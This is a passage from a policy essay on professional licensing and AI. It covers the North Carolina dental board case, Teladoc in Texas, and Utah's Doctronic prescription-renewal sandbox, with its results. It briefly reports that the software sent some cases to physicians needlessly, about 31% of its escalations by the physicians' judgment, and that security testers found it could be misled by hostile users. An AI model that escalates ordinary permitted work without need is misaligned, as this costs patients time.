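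The value of a sign-off depends on how many errors the reviewer catches and how much time that takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that software makes a dangerous error in one renewal out of 1,000, and that a physician who spends two minutes on each renewal catches 60% of them. In a million renewals, the physicians would catch 600 errors in about 33,300 hours. Now suppose the riskiest tenth of the renewals contains 80% of the errors. Reviewing only that tenth would catch

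0.6 × 800 = 480 errors

in about 3,300 hours. Reviewing everything else would catch another 120 errors, at 250 hours each. Those hours might prevent more harm if the physicians spent them seeing patients. A rule that requires sign-off only for listed drugs or high-risk patients could therefore keep most of the benefit, provided that somebody can tell in advance which cases are risky.

An outright ban is the most restrictive kind of rule. The Illinois law on AI therapy also binds license holders, so it looks less like pure protectionism, but it sets no standard that a tested product could meet.

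### The EU's proportionality test

The European Union has turned questions like these into a legal procedure. Under Directive 2018/958, which member states had to write into national law by July 2020, a government must assess any new or changed rule that restricts a regulated profession before adopting it. An American legislature could use the main steps as a checklist:

1. State the public interest that the rule serves. Protecting consumers or patients counts, but a purely economic reason, such as protecting a profession's income, does not.
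2. Describe the risk, with figures where possible.
3. Explain why existing law, including consumer protection and product safety law, is not enough.
4. Check that the rule would reduce the risk and that the state treats similar risks in a similar way.
5. Look for a less restrictive alternative. If only the client is at risk, consider in particular whether the state could avoid reserving the work for one profession.
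6. Consider the effect on consumers' choice and the quality of the service, and the combined effect with rules already in force.

The government must also consult the people affected and keep the rule under review after adopting it. Where relevant, it should consider whether technology has changed the gap in knowledge between clients and professionals. That seems especially important for AI, since a good chatbot may make patients less dependent on a doctor's word and a misleading one may leave them worse informed than before.

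The April 2025 text of S7263 would have had trouble at the third and fifth steps. The Federal Trade Commission had already used ordinary advertising law against DoNotPay's claims about its "robot lawyer," so the sponsors would have had to explain why such enforcement wasn't enough. They might have answered that the commission acted years after the company started. They would have had much more trouble explaining why a ban on impersonation wouldn't be enough, since they later adopted one.

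A 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice shows how the fourth step can expose a weak safety case. Germany set minimum fees for architects' and engineers' planning work, saying they protected quality. The court accepted that minimum fees could do so in principle. But it ruled against Germany's fees because the country also let people without proven qualifications do the same work, so it wasn't pursuing quality consistently. The case arose under an older directive, but the reasoning is the same.

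It is harder to say how well the 2018 procedure works. Nobody knows how many bad rules it has prevented, partly because a ministry that drops a proposal early may leave no public record. Governments assess their own proposals, and the European Commission has opened infringement proceedings against several governments over how they adopted the directive. Governments get more leeway on health rules because they must also consider the aim of a high level of health protection.

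American sunrise reviews suggest that an assessment may not be enough. Legislatures enacted new licenses about twice as often as reviewers recommended them, and the results depended heavily on who did the reviewing. An assessment is probably most useful when a government has to publish it before the vote, so that opponents and reporters can check the reasons.

### Why a legislator might still choose a broad rule

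A serious argument for broad rules is that narrow ones are easier to evade and harder to enforce. A company can obey a ban on impersonating doctors by calling its chatbot a "health guide" that gives the same advice. An agency enforcing a performance standard has to test each new version of the software, and few licensing boards have the staff for that. By contrast, an inspector enforcing the Illinois law mainly has to find out whether a licensed professional conducted the therapy.

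The amended S7263 has gaps of this kind. It presumes that the operator knows a chatbot can't lawfully practice, but the attorney general would probably still have to prove that the operator knew about the impersonation. The exception for users who get around the safeguards could be a bigger problem. If an operator's terms of service forbid users to create therapist characters like those on Character.AI, the operator might argue that the creators broke the terms, and escape liability even for harm to other users.

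Broad rules are not always easier to enforce, though. The April 2025 text covered many more chatbots, but courts would have had to decide what "substantive" meant in each profession, which is partly why the bar committee expected trouble. Users can also get around a broad ban. For example, people in Nevada who lose access to a therapy bot can turn to a general assistant, which the state's ban probably doesn't cover. A clear boundary makes a rule easier to enforce, and narrow rules, such as a ban on displaying a license number the state never issued, can have one too.

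The choice also depends on what a broad rule would cost the people who use safe products. Let *H* be the yearly injuries from dangerous products if there were no rule, let *n* and *b* be the shares of them that the narrow and broad rules would prevent, and let *L* be the injuries that safe products prevent and a broad rule would bring back. The broad rule is better when

(b − n) × H > L.

Suppose dangerous products would injure 100 people a year. A ban would prevent 90 of those injuries, but it would also remove safe products that prevent 30 injuries a year among people who have no other help. The ban is then better than a narrow rule that keeps the safe products only if the narrow rule would prevent fewer than 60 injuries. If evasion is so easy that the narrow rule would prevent only 40, the ban would prevent 50 more injuries from dangerous products but allow the 30 that safe products would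 have prevented. If the narrow rule would prevent 75, the ban would prevent only 15 more and still allow those 30.

A legislature often can't estimate *n* before companies have had a chance to evade the rule. It could start with the narrow rule, have the enforcing agency count the cases it failed to reach, and widen the rule if there are many. If the harm is death, waiting for that count may be unacceptable, and a temporary ban could be the better start. The ban should have an expiry date and allow supervised research. Without that research, the state will have no better evidence when the ban ends than when it began.

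## Check who decides

A rule's effect depends on its wording and on who interprets it. North Carolina's dental law reserves stain removal for dentists but doesn't mention whitening. Most members of the state's dental board sold whitening, and the board interpreted the law as covering the cheaper whitening sold in shopping malls. Before a state gives a board power over an AI product, it's worth finding out who sits on the board, who funds it and who can overrule it.

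### Who sits on a licensing board and who pays for it

Practicing members of a profession usually control its licensing board. The US Supreme Court's 2015 opinion on North Carolina's dental board, which FindLaw reproduces, describes a typical arrangement. Six of the eight members had to be practicing dentists, and the state's other dentists elected them. Hygienists elected the seventh member, and the governor appointed a consumer as the eighth. Public officials had no legal means of removing an elected member.

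Dentists and hygienists funded the board through dues and fees, according to the Federal Trade Commission's opinion in the same case, *In the Matter of the North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*, by Commissioner Rosch. Candidates in a contested election could tell voters where they stood on issues the board might decide, but the people who wanted cheaper whitening had no vote.

Lawyers have a slightly different system. State supreme courts have the power to license them and delegate much of that power to the state bar association or an agency close to it. Nonlawyers sit on some of the panels but are never a majority.

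The board members who know the work best also earn their living from it. The case for putting practitioners in charge anyway is that hardly anyone else can judge the work. Blair and Durrance, who criticize licensing boards, ask who but a physician could evaluate a would-be physician.

A medical board's expertise covers only part of an AI dispute. Its physicians can say which missed drug interactions would be dangerous, but the board may need outside statisticians to measure how often software misses them. The members' financial interests also differ, since software that renews prescriptions threatens a family doctor's income much more than a surgeon's.

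### How North Carolina's dentists shut out teeth whiteners

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s. Around 2003, salons, spas and mall kiosks started doing it with similar peroxide products at much lower prices. The board then received complaints, almost all from dentists, many of whom earned money from whitening. The complaints often mentioned the competitors' prices but rarely a possible injury to a customer.

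A dentist on the board ran the investigation. The hygienist and the consumer member took no part, although they had the authority to. Eight of the ten people who served on the board in those years had earned substantial fees from whitening. The board's chief operations officer said it was "going forth to do battle."

Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters telling 29 whitening providers and manufacturers to stop. Some of the letters warned that unlicensed whitening was a crime. From 2007 the board sent letters based on complaints it had not investigated. It had no power to order anyone to stop. It could sue, as any resident could, or ask a prosecutor to bring charges, and a court would then have decided whether whitening was dentistry. But some recipients thought the letters were legally binding.

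The board also wrote to 11 mall operators, asking them not to rent space to whitening kiosks, and got the state's cosmetology board to post a warning to its own license holders. Some malls canceled leases, many providers stopped offering the service, and several suppliers left the state.

The FTC charged the board in 2010 with unlawfully excluding competitors and ruled against it in 2011. It rejected the board's safety defense, citing "a wealth of evidence" that whitening by nondentists is safe. The FTC had both brought the case and decided it, but a federal appeals court upheld its decision. The FTC ordered the board to stop sending the letters, though the board could still sue, and to tell earlier recipients that they could ask a state court to rule on whether their business was legal.

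The board's main defense was that it was a state agency. Since *Parker v. Brown* in 1943, federal antitrust law has not applied to a state's own decisions to restrict competition. The American Dental Association (2014) and the AMA filed a joint brief supporting the board. In February 2015 the Supreme Court rejected the defense, six to three. It held that when a controlling number of a board's decision makers are active in the market it regulates, the board shares the state's immunity only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises what the board does. The North Carolina board didn't claim that the state had supervised it.

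Justice Kennedy, who wrote the opinion, relied on the "structural risk" that people active in a market will confuse their own interests with the state's, and did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. A legislator can assess that risk from a list of a board's members, without knowing their motives.

After a board loses its immunity, someone still has to show that it unreasonably restrained competition to prove that it broke the law. The FTC had done so here.

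Justice Alito's dissent raised practical objections that still matter when designing a board. He asked how many members make a "controlling number," and whether a dentist who doesn't sell whitening counts as active in that market. He also pointed out that an industry can capture a regulator in many ways, so a test based only on membership will miss some of them. He wrote that staffing the dental board with accountants would reduce self-interest, but the state would lose the expertise it needs.

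### What counts as active supervision

The Supreme Court described active supervision as flexible and said that the state need not manage a board day to day. It listed only four constant requirements:

1. The supervisor reviews the substance of the board's decision, and not merely the procedure.
2. The supervisor can veto or change the decision.
3. The supervisor actually decides. A power of review that nobody uses is not enough.
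4. The supervisor is not active in the market.

North Carolina already had a body that could have done some of this. Its Rules Review Commission, whose members the legislature appoints, had to approve the dental board's formal rules. But the board never made a formal rule about teeth whitening, so the commission had nothing to review.

An AI company could face the same kind of informal pressure, with an app store or a pharmacy chain in place of the mall operators. The form of a board's action therefore matters, because a warning letter can shut a company out without the review that a formal rule would require.

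The ruling has had less effect than the dentists' allies feared. Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt who studies licensing, finds that it hasn't led to widespread antitrust liability for boards, mainly because courts have required little before accepting that a state supervises them. The ABA Journal's *SCOTUS smiles on nondentist teeth whiteners, allows antitrust action against dentistry board* reports that the North Carolina State Bar had warned the decision could affect its power over unlicensed legal practice. LegalZoom's antitrust suit against the bar could have tested this, but it ended in the settlement.

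### Teladoc and the Texas Medical Board

Teladoc, which connects patients with doctors remotely, was another early user of the ruling. It had already beaten the Texas Medical Board twice on procedural grounds, according to JD Supra. A court first threw out the board's reading of state law because the board had in effect made a rule without publishing it. The board then issued an emergency rule requiring doctors to examine patients in person before prescribing, and Teladoc won an injunction after arguing that no "imminent peril" justified it. In April 2015 the board adopted the requirement through the ordinary process, and Teladoc sued the board under federal antitrust law.

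Judge Pitman put the rule on hold shortly before it was due to take effect on June 3. He noted that Texas was short of physicians, especially in rural areas, and reasoned that losing Teladoc's doctors would hurt patients as well as the company, The Texas Tribune reported. In December the court refused to dismiss the suit. Both sides agreed that the board needed active supervision but disagreed about whether it had any. *Another Setback for State Regulatory Boards*, by Wagner and Fundakowski, reports that the court followed the dental case and looked for a supervisor who could veto or modify particular decisions.

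The board appealed. According to The Hospitalist, the Justice Department and the FTC told the appeals court that the board's rules were anticompetitive and that the board was not immune, while the AMA and the Texas Medical Association argued that it should be. The board dropped the appeal in October 2016. MLex's *Texas Medical Board drops appeal in Teladoc case* (2016) reports that, according to Teladoc, the board called the decision "purely strategic."

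The Texas legislature ended the dispute in 2017 by passing a law that let doctors take on patients remotely without first seeing them in person. The FTC then closed its investigation of the board, and Teladoc dropped its suit that November, as Perlman (2017) reported in *Teladoc Drops Antitrust Suit Against Texas Med Board*. Two years earlier, Teladoc had sent more than a dozen lobbyists to the state capitol to ask for help against the board, but had failed. Lobbying deserves the same scrutiny whether it seeks to open a market or close it.

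No court decided whether the in-person rule broke antitrust law or whether Teladoc's visits were safe. The case is good evidence that a plausible antitrust claim can delay a board's rule for years, but it is very weak evidence about telemedicine. The later convictions of Done's executives showed that remote prescribing can be dangerous. An in-person requirement would have made Done's business much harder to run, but it would also have applied to rural patients with sinus infections.

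### What antitrust law doesn't reach

An association that wants to exclude a competitor can avoid most of this legal risk by asking the legislature to do it. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which comes from Supreme Court cases of 1961 and 1965, people generally don't violate antitrust law by lobbying for a law, even if they do it to ruin a competitor.

The 1961 case arose from the rivalry between railroads and trucks that Stigler studied. A group of railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws against truckers and concealed their role by getting apparently independent groups to speak for them. The Supreme Court held that the campaign did not violate the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, despite the deception. It reasoned that otherwise people could not safely tell legislators what they wanted, and legislators would lose a source of information. A narrow exception covers shams,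 such as when a company files a series of baseless lawsuits only to burden a rival.

| What happened | Can antitrust law reach it? |
|---|---|
| South Carolina's optometrists lobbied for a ban on online eye tests | Generally no |
| South Carolina's legislature passed the ban | No, since it was the state's own decision |
| North Carolina's dental board sent letters without state supervision | Yes |
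| The AMA told its members that it was unethical to associate with chiropractors | Yes, and a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against it in 1990 |
| Makers of steel electrical conduit packed a private association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its model code | Yes, the Supreme Court held in 1988 |

The last two cases are relevant to AI because professional associations also set ethical rules and standards for their members. The AMA is free to seek a law requiring AI to work under a physician's direction. But if it told physicians that working with an AI company was unethical, a court could examine whether that was a boycott.

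Antitrust law is therefore of little use against most of the restrictions on AI that professions have sought, because these are mainly statutes. A legislator can't assume that someone will later stop a law that protects a profession from competition.

### Federal action in 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025 the Justice Department asked the public to identify "unnecessary laws and regulations that raise the highest barriers to competition," including state laws, according to ICLE, a law and economics research center. The FTC made a similar request about federal rules, including those with excessive licensing requirements.

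The agencies have since concentrated on the American Bar Association (ABA), whose accreditation of law schools many states use to decide who may take the bar exam. FTC staff wrote to the Texas Supreme Court in December 2025 in favor of ending that reliance, and the court did so on January 6, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Florida's court made a similar change the same month, and the agencies have encouraged courts in Tennessee and Ohio to make similar changes.

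The FTC and DOJ's reasoning resembles the Supreme Court's in the dental case. In their letter to Tennessee, *Potential Regulatory Reforms to Increase Access to Quality Legal Representation* (2026), the agencies argue that practicing lawyers benefit from a shortage of lawyers and that law school staff benefit from blocking cheaper schools. Of the 21 members of the ABA council that accredits law schools, 14 list current or former posts at law schools or universities. The council says its work is separate and independent from the rest of the ABA. The agencies reply that the ABA's House of Delegates can still send a council decision back twice before having to accept it. The membership figures show that the council has an interest in the outcome, but not which of the ABA's standards are unnecessary.

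In December 2025, the Justice Department also filed a statement in a university's suit against the American Veterinary Medical Association. The department took no side on whether the association's standards for veterinary schools were unlawful, but argued that a private association's standards are not exempt from antitrust law.

The agencies wrote to the state courts because they probably couldn't have won a lawsuit. In *Hoover v. Ronwin*, the Supreme Court treated a state supreme court's decisions on bar admission as acts of the state itself, which are immune from antitrust law (Melamid, 2026, *Law School Cartel?*). A state supreme court that banned legal chatbots would probably be immune for the same reason.

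In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement about developers that alter their AI systems' outputs to meet state law, according to Inside Privacy (2026). The FTC called the problem the "suppression of accuracy." EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objected that the statement falsely suggests a company could break federal consumer protection law by obeying a state AI law, and that the FTC has no authority to override such laws. The argument is about deceiving consumers, so it gives a state legislator almost no help in deciding whether a rule protects patients or physicians' incomes.

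### Whether a board is as strict with its own members

A board that wants to exclude outsiders for the public's safety should also act when its own license holders injure people. Allensworth's research on lawyers suggests that their regulators often don't. In Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Do Problematic Lawyers End Up Serving the Neediest Clients?*, a summary of her work, about 3% of complaints against lawyers lead to any discipline. About two-thirds of those cases end in a private warning, so out of 1,000 complaints the public would learn of about

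1,000 × 0.03 × 1/3 = 10.

Discipline can also take years. In Tennessee, a lawyer who was the treasurer of a nonprofit that helped homeless people took $5,454 from it and kept practicing for the four years the case lasted. The disciplinary board thought a reprimand was enough because he was remorseful and had a gambling addiction. A court briefly suspended him instead, and he returned to practice in 2020.

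Allensworth hypothesizes that lawyers with disciplinary records tend to end up working alone and serving poor clients, though she acknowledges that data on discipline are scarce. If she is right, the lawyer a poor client would otherwise have found may be worse than the average lawyer, and comparing a chatbot with good lawyers would be too strict a test.

Regulators of lawyers have several replies. Some warn on their complaint forms that clients often misunderstand what counts as acceptable practice, so a low rate of discipline may partly reflect weak complaints. We can't tell from the 3% figure how many of the other 97% of complaints had merit. The state also can't take away a license without due process, because a license is a form of property. Defenders of strict entry rules add that the rules keep bad lawyers out. One study found that people with poor bar exam scores were more likely to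 face discipline later, though critics call the correlation minimal.

Comparing the total rates for members and outsiders would be unfair to a board, because it's easier to prove that someone has no license than that a licensed person was careless. A better check separates the complaints that describe an injured client. Suppose, with invented figures, that a board gets these complaints in a year:

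| Complaints | Number | Board acted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, injury alleged | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Members, no injury alleged | 160 | 4 | 2.5% |
| Outsiders, injury alleged | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Outsiders, no injury alleged | 18 | 14 | 78% |

This board is almost four times as likely to act against an outsider who hasn't hurt anyone as against a member accused of hurting someone. There may be an innocent explanation, but the board should have to give it. Reporters can ask a board for these numbers and ask who filed the complaints, since lawyers file many of the complaints about unauthorized practice.

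A board that fails the check may still be right about a particular AI product. The failure is a reason to let someone else make the final decision and to give less weight to the board's unsupported assurances about safety.

### Keep the expertise and dilute the interest

**Public members** are the most familiar remedy, but the North Carolina board's one consumer member took no part in the teeth-whitening investigation, and would have had only one vote in eight. Allensworth proposes disciplinary panels that lawyers don't dominate, with seats for other professionals and members of the community. It's unclear how much this would change decisions, because laypeople may defer to the practitioners who explain the evidence to them. For AI disputes, a state could fill some of these seats with people who know how to test software, such as statisticians or patient safety researchers.

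A state could also choose practitioners who don't sell the service in question. Alito used the example of an orthodontist who doesn't whiten teeth to criticize the Court's test, but it also suggests a sensible rule for recusal. A salaried hospital pharmacist could judge prescription software with much less at stake than a doctor who charges for renewal visits. Choosing such practitioners would not remove loyalty to colleagues.

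**Outside review** leaves the board in place but gives an official the power to veto its decisions. The official should have to approve warning letters as well as formal rules, and publish the reasons for each decision. This need not be much work, since one person could easily have read the dental board's 47 letters. The Tennessee lawyer's case suggests that a reviewer can also be stricter than the board. The main danger is that a reviewer without technical knowledge will approve whatever the board sends. Companies and professions can also lobby reviewers.

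**An advisory role** lets a board state its objections while another agency decides. Utah's medical board has this role. An advisory board has to persuade the agency, so it has more reason to produce evidence. But the agency may have its own interests, particularly if its job includes attracting technology companies. It can also ignore the people who know most about the danger, as happened when the medical board was left out of Utah's prescription pilot. A state could require the agency to consult the board before approving a product and to answer each safety objection in writing.

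For AI products, an advisory role with a duty to answer seems better than adding one or two public members, because it takes the final decision away from the competitors. The board should keep its power to discipline license holders who use AI carelessly. The agency's officials should disclose past work for AI companies and any plans to join one, just as board members should disclose what they earn from the service they want to protect.

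## Run a supervised trial

If nobody has tested an AI product, neither the objector nor the company can show whether it is safe, and a ban leaves it untested. A state can instead let the company serve a limited number of people under supervision and count the errors. Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, thinks proving that the tools work is a bigger obstacle for the industry than policy.

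A regulatory sandbox gives such a trial a legal basis by waiving rules for a company that accepts safeguards and reporting duties in return. Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a sandbox for AI. The office can't waive a rule alone, because the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Besides prescription renewals, Utah has made agreements covering some dental diagnoses and a youth therapy program in schools, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

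The renewal pilot with Doctronic has the fullest public record, but its design lacked several features that would have made the results more convincing to the doctors who objected.

### What the state waived

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's software authorize prescription renewals for Utah residents. Despite the title, both sides signed it in October 2025. The Division of Professional Licensing promised not to treat the renewals as unlicensed practice and waived some duties of telehealth providers, including the duty to keep a medical record for each patient.

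The waiver also covers some clinicians. Each prescription carries a licensed physician's name, but the division agreed not to discipline a clinician who relies on the software, only lends a name to the renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. That is hard to reconcile with the office's FAQ, which describes the licensing standards for the responsible professionals as "untouched."

Patients can still sue, and privacy law still applies. Utah can't waive federal law, but the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

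In return, Doctronic has to tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. It may not sell their data. Every month it must report how many requests the software accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, any complaints, and a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm it learns of. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

### Which renewals the software may handle

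The software may only renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't change the dose, and patients may get only a limited number of renewals before they have to see a clinician. It covers about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists the exclusions as controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Clinicians advising the state had a few more drugs removed before the launch. The laboratory exclusion is looser than it sounds, though. The drugs eligible for renewal include metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, and the memo includes kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests among the results that could help a clinician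 decide on a renewal.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software compares this with records from Surescripts, a network that shows which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and whether the treatment is working. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves the renewal. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point.

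### The three phases

Physicians check less as the pilot advances. Under the signed agreement:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Published accounts of these terms differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the agreement requires. A reporter who relied on that description could make the objectors' case look stronger than it is.

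The state later tightened the conditions for leaving phase one. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 filled prescriptions separately, and the office must still approve the move. This is an improvement. If blood thinners made up 2% of renewals, the original 250 patients would have included only about five people taking them. Results for blood pressure pills would then have led physicians to stop checking blood thinner renewals in advance.

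The agreement lists the rates Doctronic must measure, such as how often it agrees with physicians, but it doesn't set a pass mark. Utah set one in its next renewal pilot, with the psychiatric company Legion Health. Legion's software has to agree with clinicians in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and then reach 99% in the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

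### The objections and who made them

The medical board learned of the pilot after the system was live. When the office's director, Zach Boyd, attended the board's March 2026 meeting, several members objected that Doctronic was renewing prescriptions without seeing the patients, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). In its letter of April 20, the board then warned about outdated treatment and requested a suspension.

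The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day because physicians were still approving every renewal. It invited the board to review the pilot's data and help assess future proposals. It also pointed out that a public board should agree on such letters in open meetings. Eleven of the 14 members had signed. In May the board ratified the letter unanimously, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Both public members attended and explained why they hadn't signed, but the minutes don't include their reasons. Those would have been useful, because the public members were the least likely to lose income to the software.

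Other objections came from people who don't earn money from renewals. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, pointed out in *JAMA Health Forum* that there was little pre-launch evidence, no plan for an independent evaluation, and a disclaimer of liability in Doctronic's terms of service. She also worried that patients would miss preventive care, because doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring people in for checkups (Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarizes the article). The state later listed Mello among its healthcare AI advisers.

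Public Citizen backed the medical board in May. In a July letter published by Public Citizen (2026), 11 organizations asked the national federation of medical boards to push its members to oppose such systems until their legality and safety had been reviewed.

The American College of Physicians, whose members do have income at stake, asked for much the same independent evidence as Mello. But the AMA's 2026 policy would keep the software under a physician's direction whatever the evidence showed.

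The most specific objections concerned particular drugs and missing information:

| Objection | Who made it | What the state did |
|---|---|---|
| A patient on a blood thinner may have developed bleeding or started a drug that makes bleeding likelier | Members of the medical and pharmacy boards | Proposed screening questions before each refill, a physician visit at about day 90 and current lab results |
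| Flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, is too risky for automatic renewal | Members of the same boards | Removed it |
| Patients may stay on outdated treatment | The medical board | Relied on the limit on renewals between visits |
| The software lacks the patient's full health record | Critics of the pilot | Proposed that Doctronic ask patients to share it or accept a free video visit |
| Hostile users could manipulate the software | Outside security testers | Relied on hard stops that block controlled drugs |
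| Doctronic disclaimed liability for malpractice | Mello | Proposed deleting the disclaimer |

The objection about blood thinners led the state to propose safeguards that address the specific harm without stopping renewals of allergy pills. A patient taking apixaban may have started ibuprofen or have surgery coming up, and a few questions can reveal either. The board's general warning was more useful because its members also named the drugs.

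The dispute over health records is harder to settle. In its memo, the office argued that ordinary renewals often happen without a full record too. Covering clinicians work through queues of requests with limited review, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. Strictly requiring a full record would also shut out people who have no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

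But the office conceded that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist can talk to the patient, and emergency doctors can examine them. The office also acknowledged that a full record helps most in long-term treatment, and that there is little precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals. A trial with a comparison group could have provided some of that data.

Outside testers found possible security vulnerabilities when someone deliberately tries to mislead the software, but the office judged that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. The board's chair, Alan Smith, raised a more ordinary version of the problem in May, when he said that the software's conclusions are only as good as the history the patient gives, and patients leave things out. Human clinicians have this problem too, so a fair test would measure how often the software and clinicians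 each miss something the patient didn't mention.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| Result | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed (91%) | about 655 |
| First or second physician agreed (97%) | about 698 |
| Neither physician agreed | about 22 |
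| Software passed the case to a physician | 280 |
| Physician thought this was needlessly cautious (31%) | about 87 |

The 22 renewals matter most because the software, acting alone, would have sent them to a pharmacy even though neither physician was ready to approve them on the information available. They weren't necessarily dangerous. When the first physicians didn't approve a renewal, they wanted more information, such as a lab result. Doctronic rated the risk in earlier disagreements as minor to moderate at most, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

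There are two reasons to be careful with the 97%. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who may have been inclined to approve. They also judged each case on the information the software had collected, so if the software failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer probably wouldn't know about it.

The third reason is arithmetic. Doctronic sent a case to a second physician when the first didn't approve it, which could only raise the agreement rate. Suppose a second physician had also looked at the 655 approved cases and had doubts about 5% of them. That would be 33 more, so the two physicians would both have approved only

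622 / 720 ≈ 86%.

The true figure could be higher or lower, but "either physician approved" is the most generous way to count.

The first physician's 91% approval rate may underrate the software, though. The second physician thought about 43 of the 65 renewals that the first didn't approve were fine. Doctors often disagree about what to check before a refill. Utah told the board that clinicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, according to the state's *Healthcare AI* slides. If so, whether a clinician agrees with the software is weak evidence of whether it made an error.

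The needless escalations take up patients' time but don't endanger them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might also let more dangerous cases through, so the results above wouldn't apply to the tuned version. The office said it wasn't in a hurry to reduce overcaution, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

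The company's earlier evidence was even weaker. Its application cited a comparison of 500 urgent care visits in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Doctronic's two founders were among the researchers, and treating a new complaint in urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another 90 days.

### Where the pilot stands

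Doctronic was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare reported on the results, seven months into the program. By then the board and the office had set up a joint working group, an idea that came up at a June board meeting with the national federation, the state medical association and outside academics. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained at that meeting that the discussion had started with how to do this without first considering whether to, according to the Utah Medical Board's June *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The group now sees proposals before the state approves them. The state has also started an independent evaluation of Doctronic and removed butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache pills, from the drug list.

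The pilot's first term ended in October 2026. Under the office's rules, continuing it takes a new decision, and none appears in the FAQ. The 12-month term started when the parties signed, but the service didn't launch until January, when about a fifth of the term was gone. Utah fixed this in its agreement with the acne treatment company Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), by starting the year when the product becomes available.

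Utah is expanding the program. In October it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). The state's two big health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, signed agreements to test tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

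On November 24 the office posted a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. It would hold the company responsible as a health care provider and would not shield it from malpractice claims, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft also defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Under that definition, the reviews in phases two and three of the Doctronic pilot would come too late to qualify.

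### What a clean record proves

About three months into the pilot, the office announced that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It's easy to work out how much such a record shows. If each renewal has a chance *p* of causing a serious incident, the chance of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

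(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 3/*n* rule, which earlier sections applied to a therapy bot and to robotaxis.

| Cases with no serious incident | Rates above this are unlikely |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or about 1 in 400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

So 250 cases without an incident rule out only a very high rate of serious injury. A rate of one patient in 200 would be unacceptable for routine refills, but there would still be about a 29% chance of seeing no injuries in 250 cases. Even after phase two, the state couldn't rule out a rate of one serious injury per 1,000 patients.

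The rule also works only if someone notices every incident. If the office hears about only half of them, the limit doubles, to 2.4% for 250 cases. A patient who bleeds after an unsuitable refill will probably go to a hospital whose staff don't know about the pilot. Slides for the medical board listed the lack of a standard way to report near misses or adverse events as a regulatory gap (State of Utah).

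In phase one, physicians checked every renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so a clean record shows that the software and the physicians together were safe. Only the cases where the physicians stepped in show what the software would have done alone, so those cases are far more informative than the absence of injuries.

### Complaints in Utah's legal services sandbox

Utah's legal services sandbox shows how to read complaint rates. In August 2020 the state's Supreme Court opened the sandbox to let businesses with nonlawyer owners, and in some cases nonlawyers and software, provide legal services under supervision. Participants report how many services they provide and how many complaints they receive. The sandbox counts three outcomes as harm: a wrong legal result, a client's failure to use a legal right because of bad advice, and the purchase of unnecessary services.

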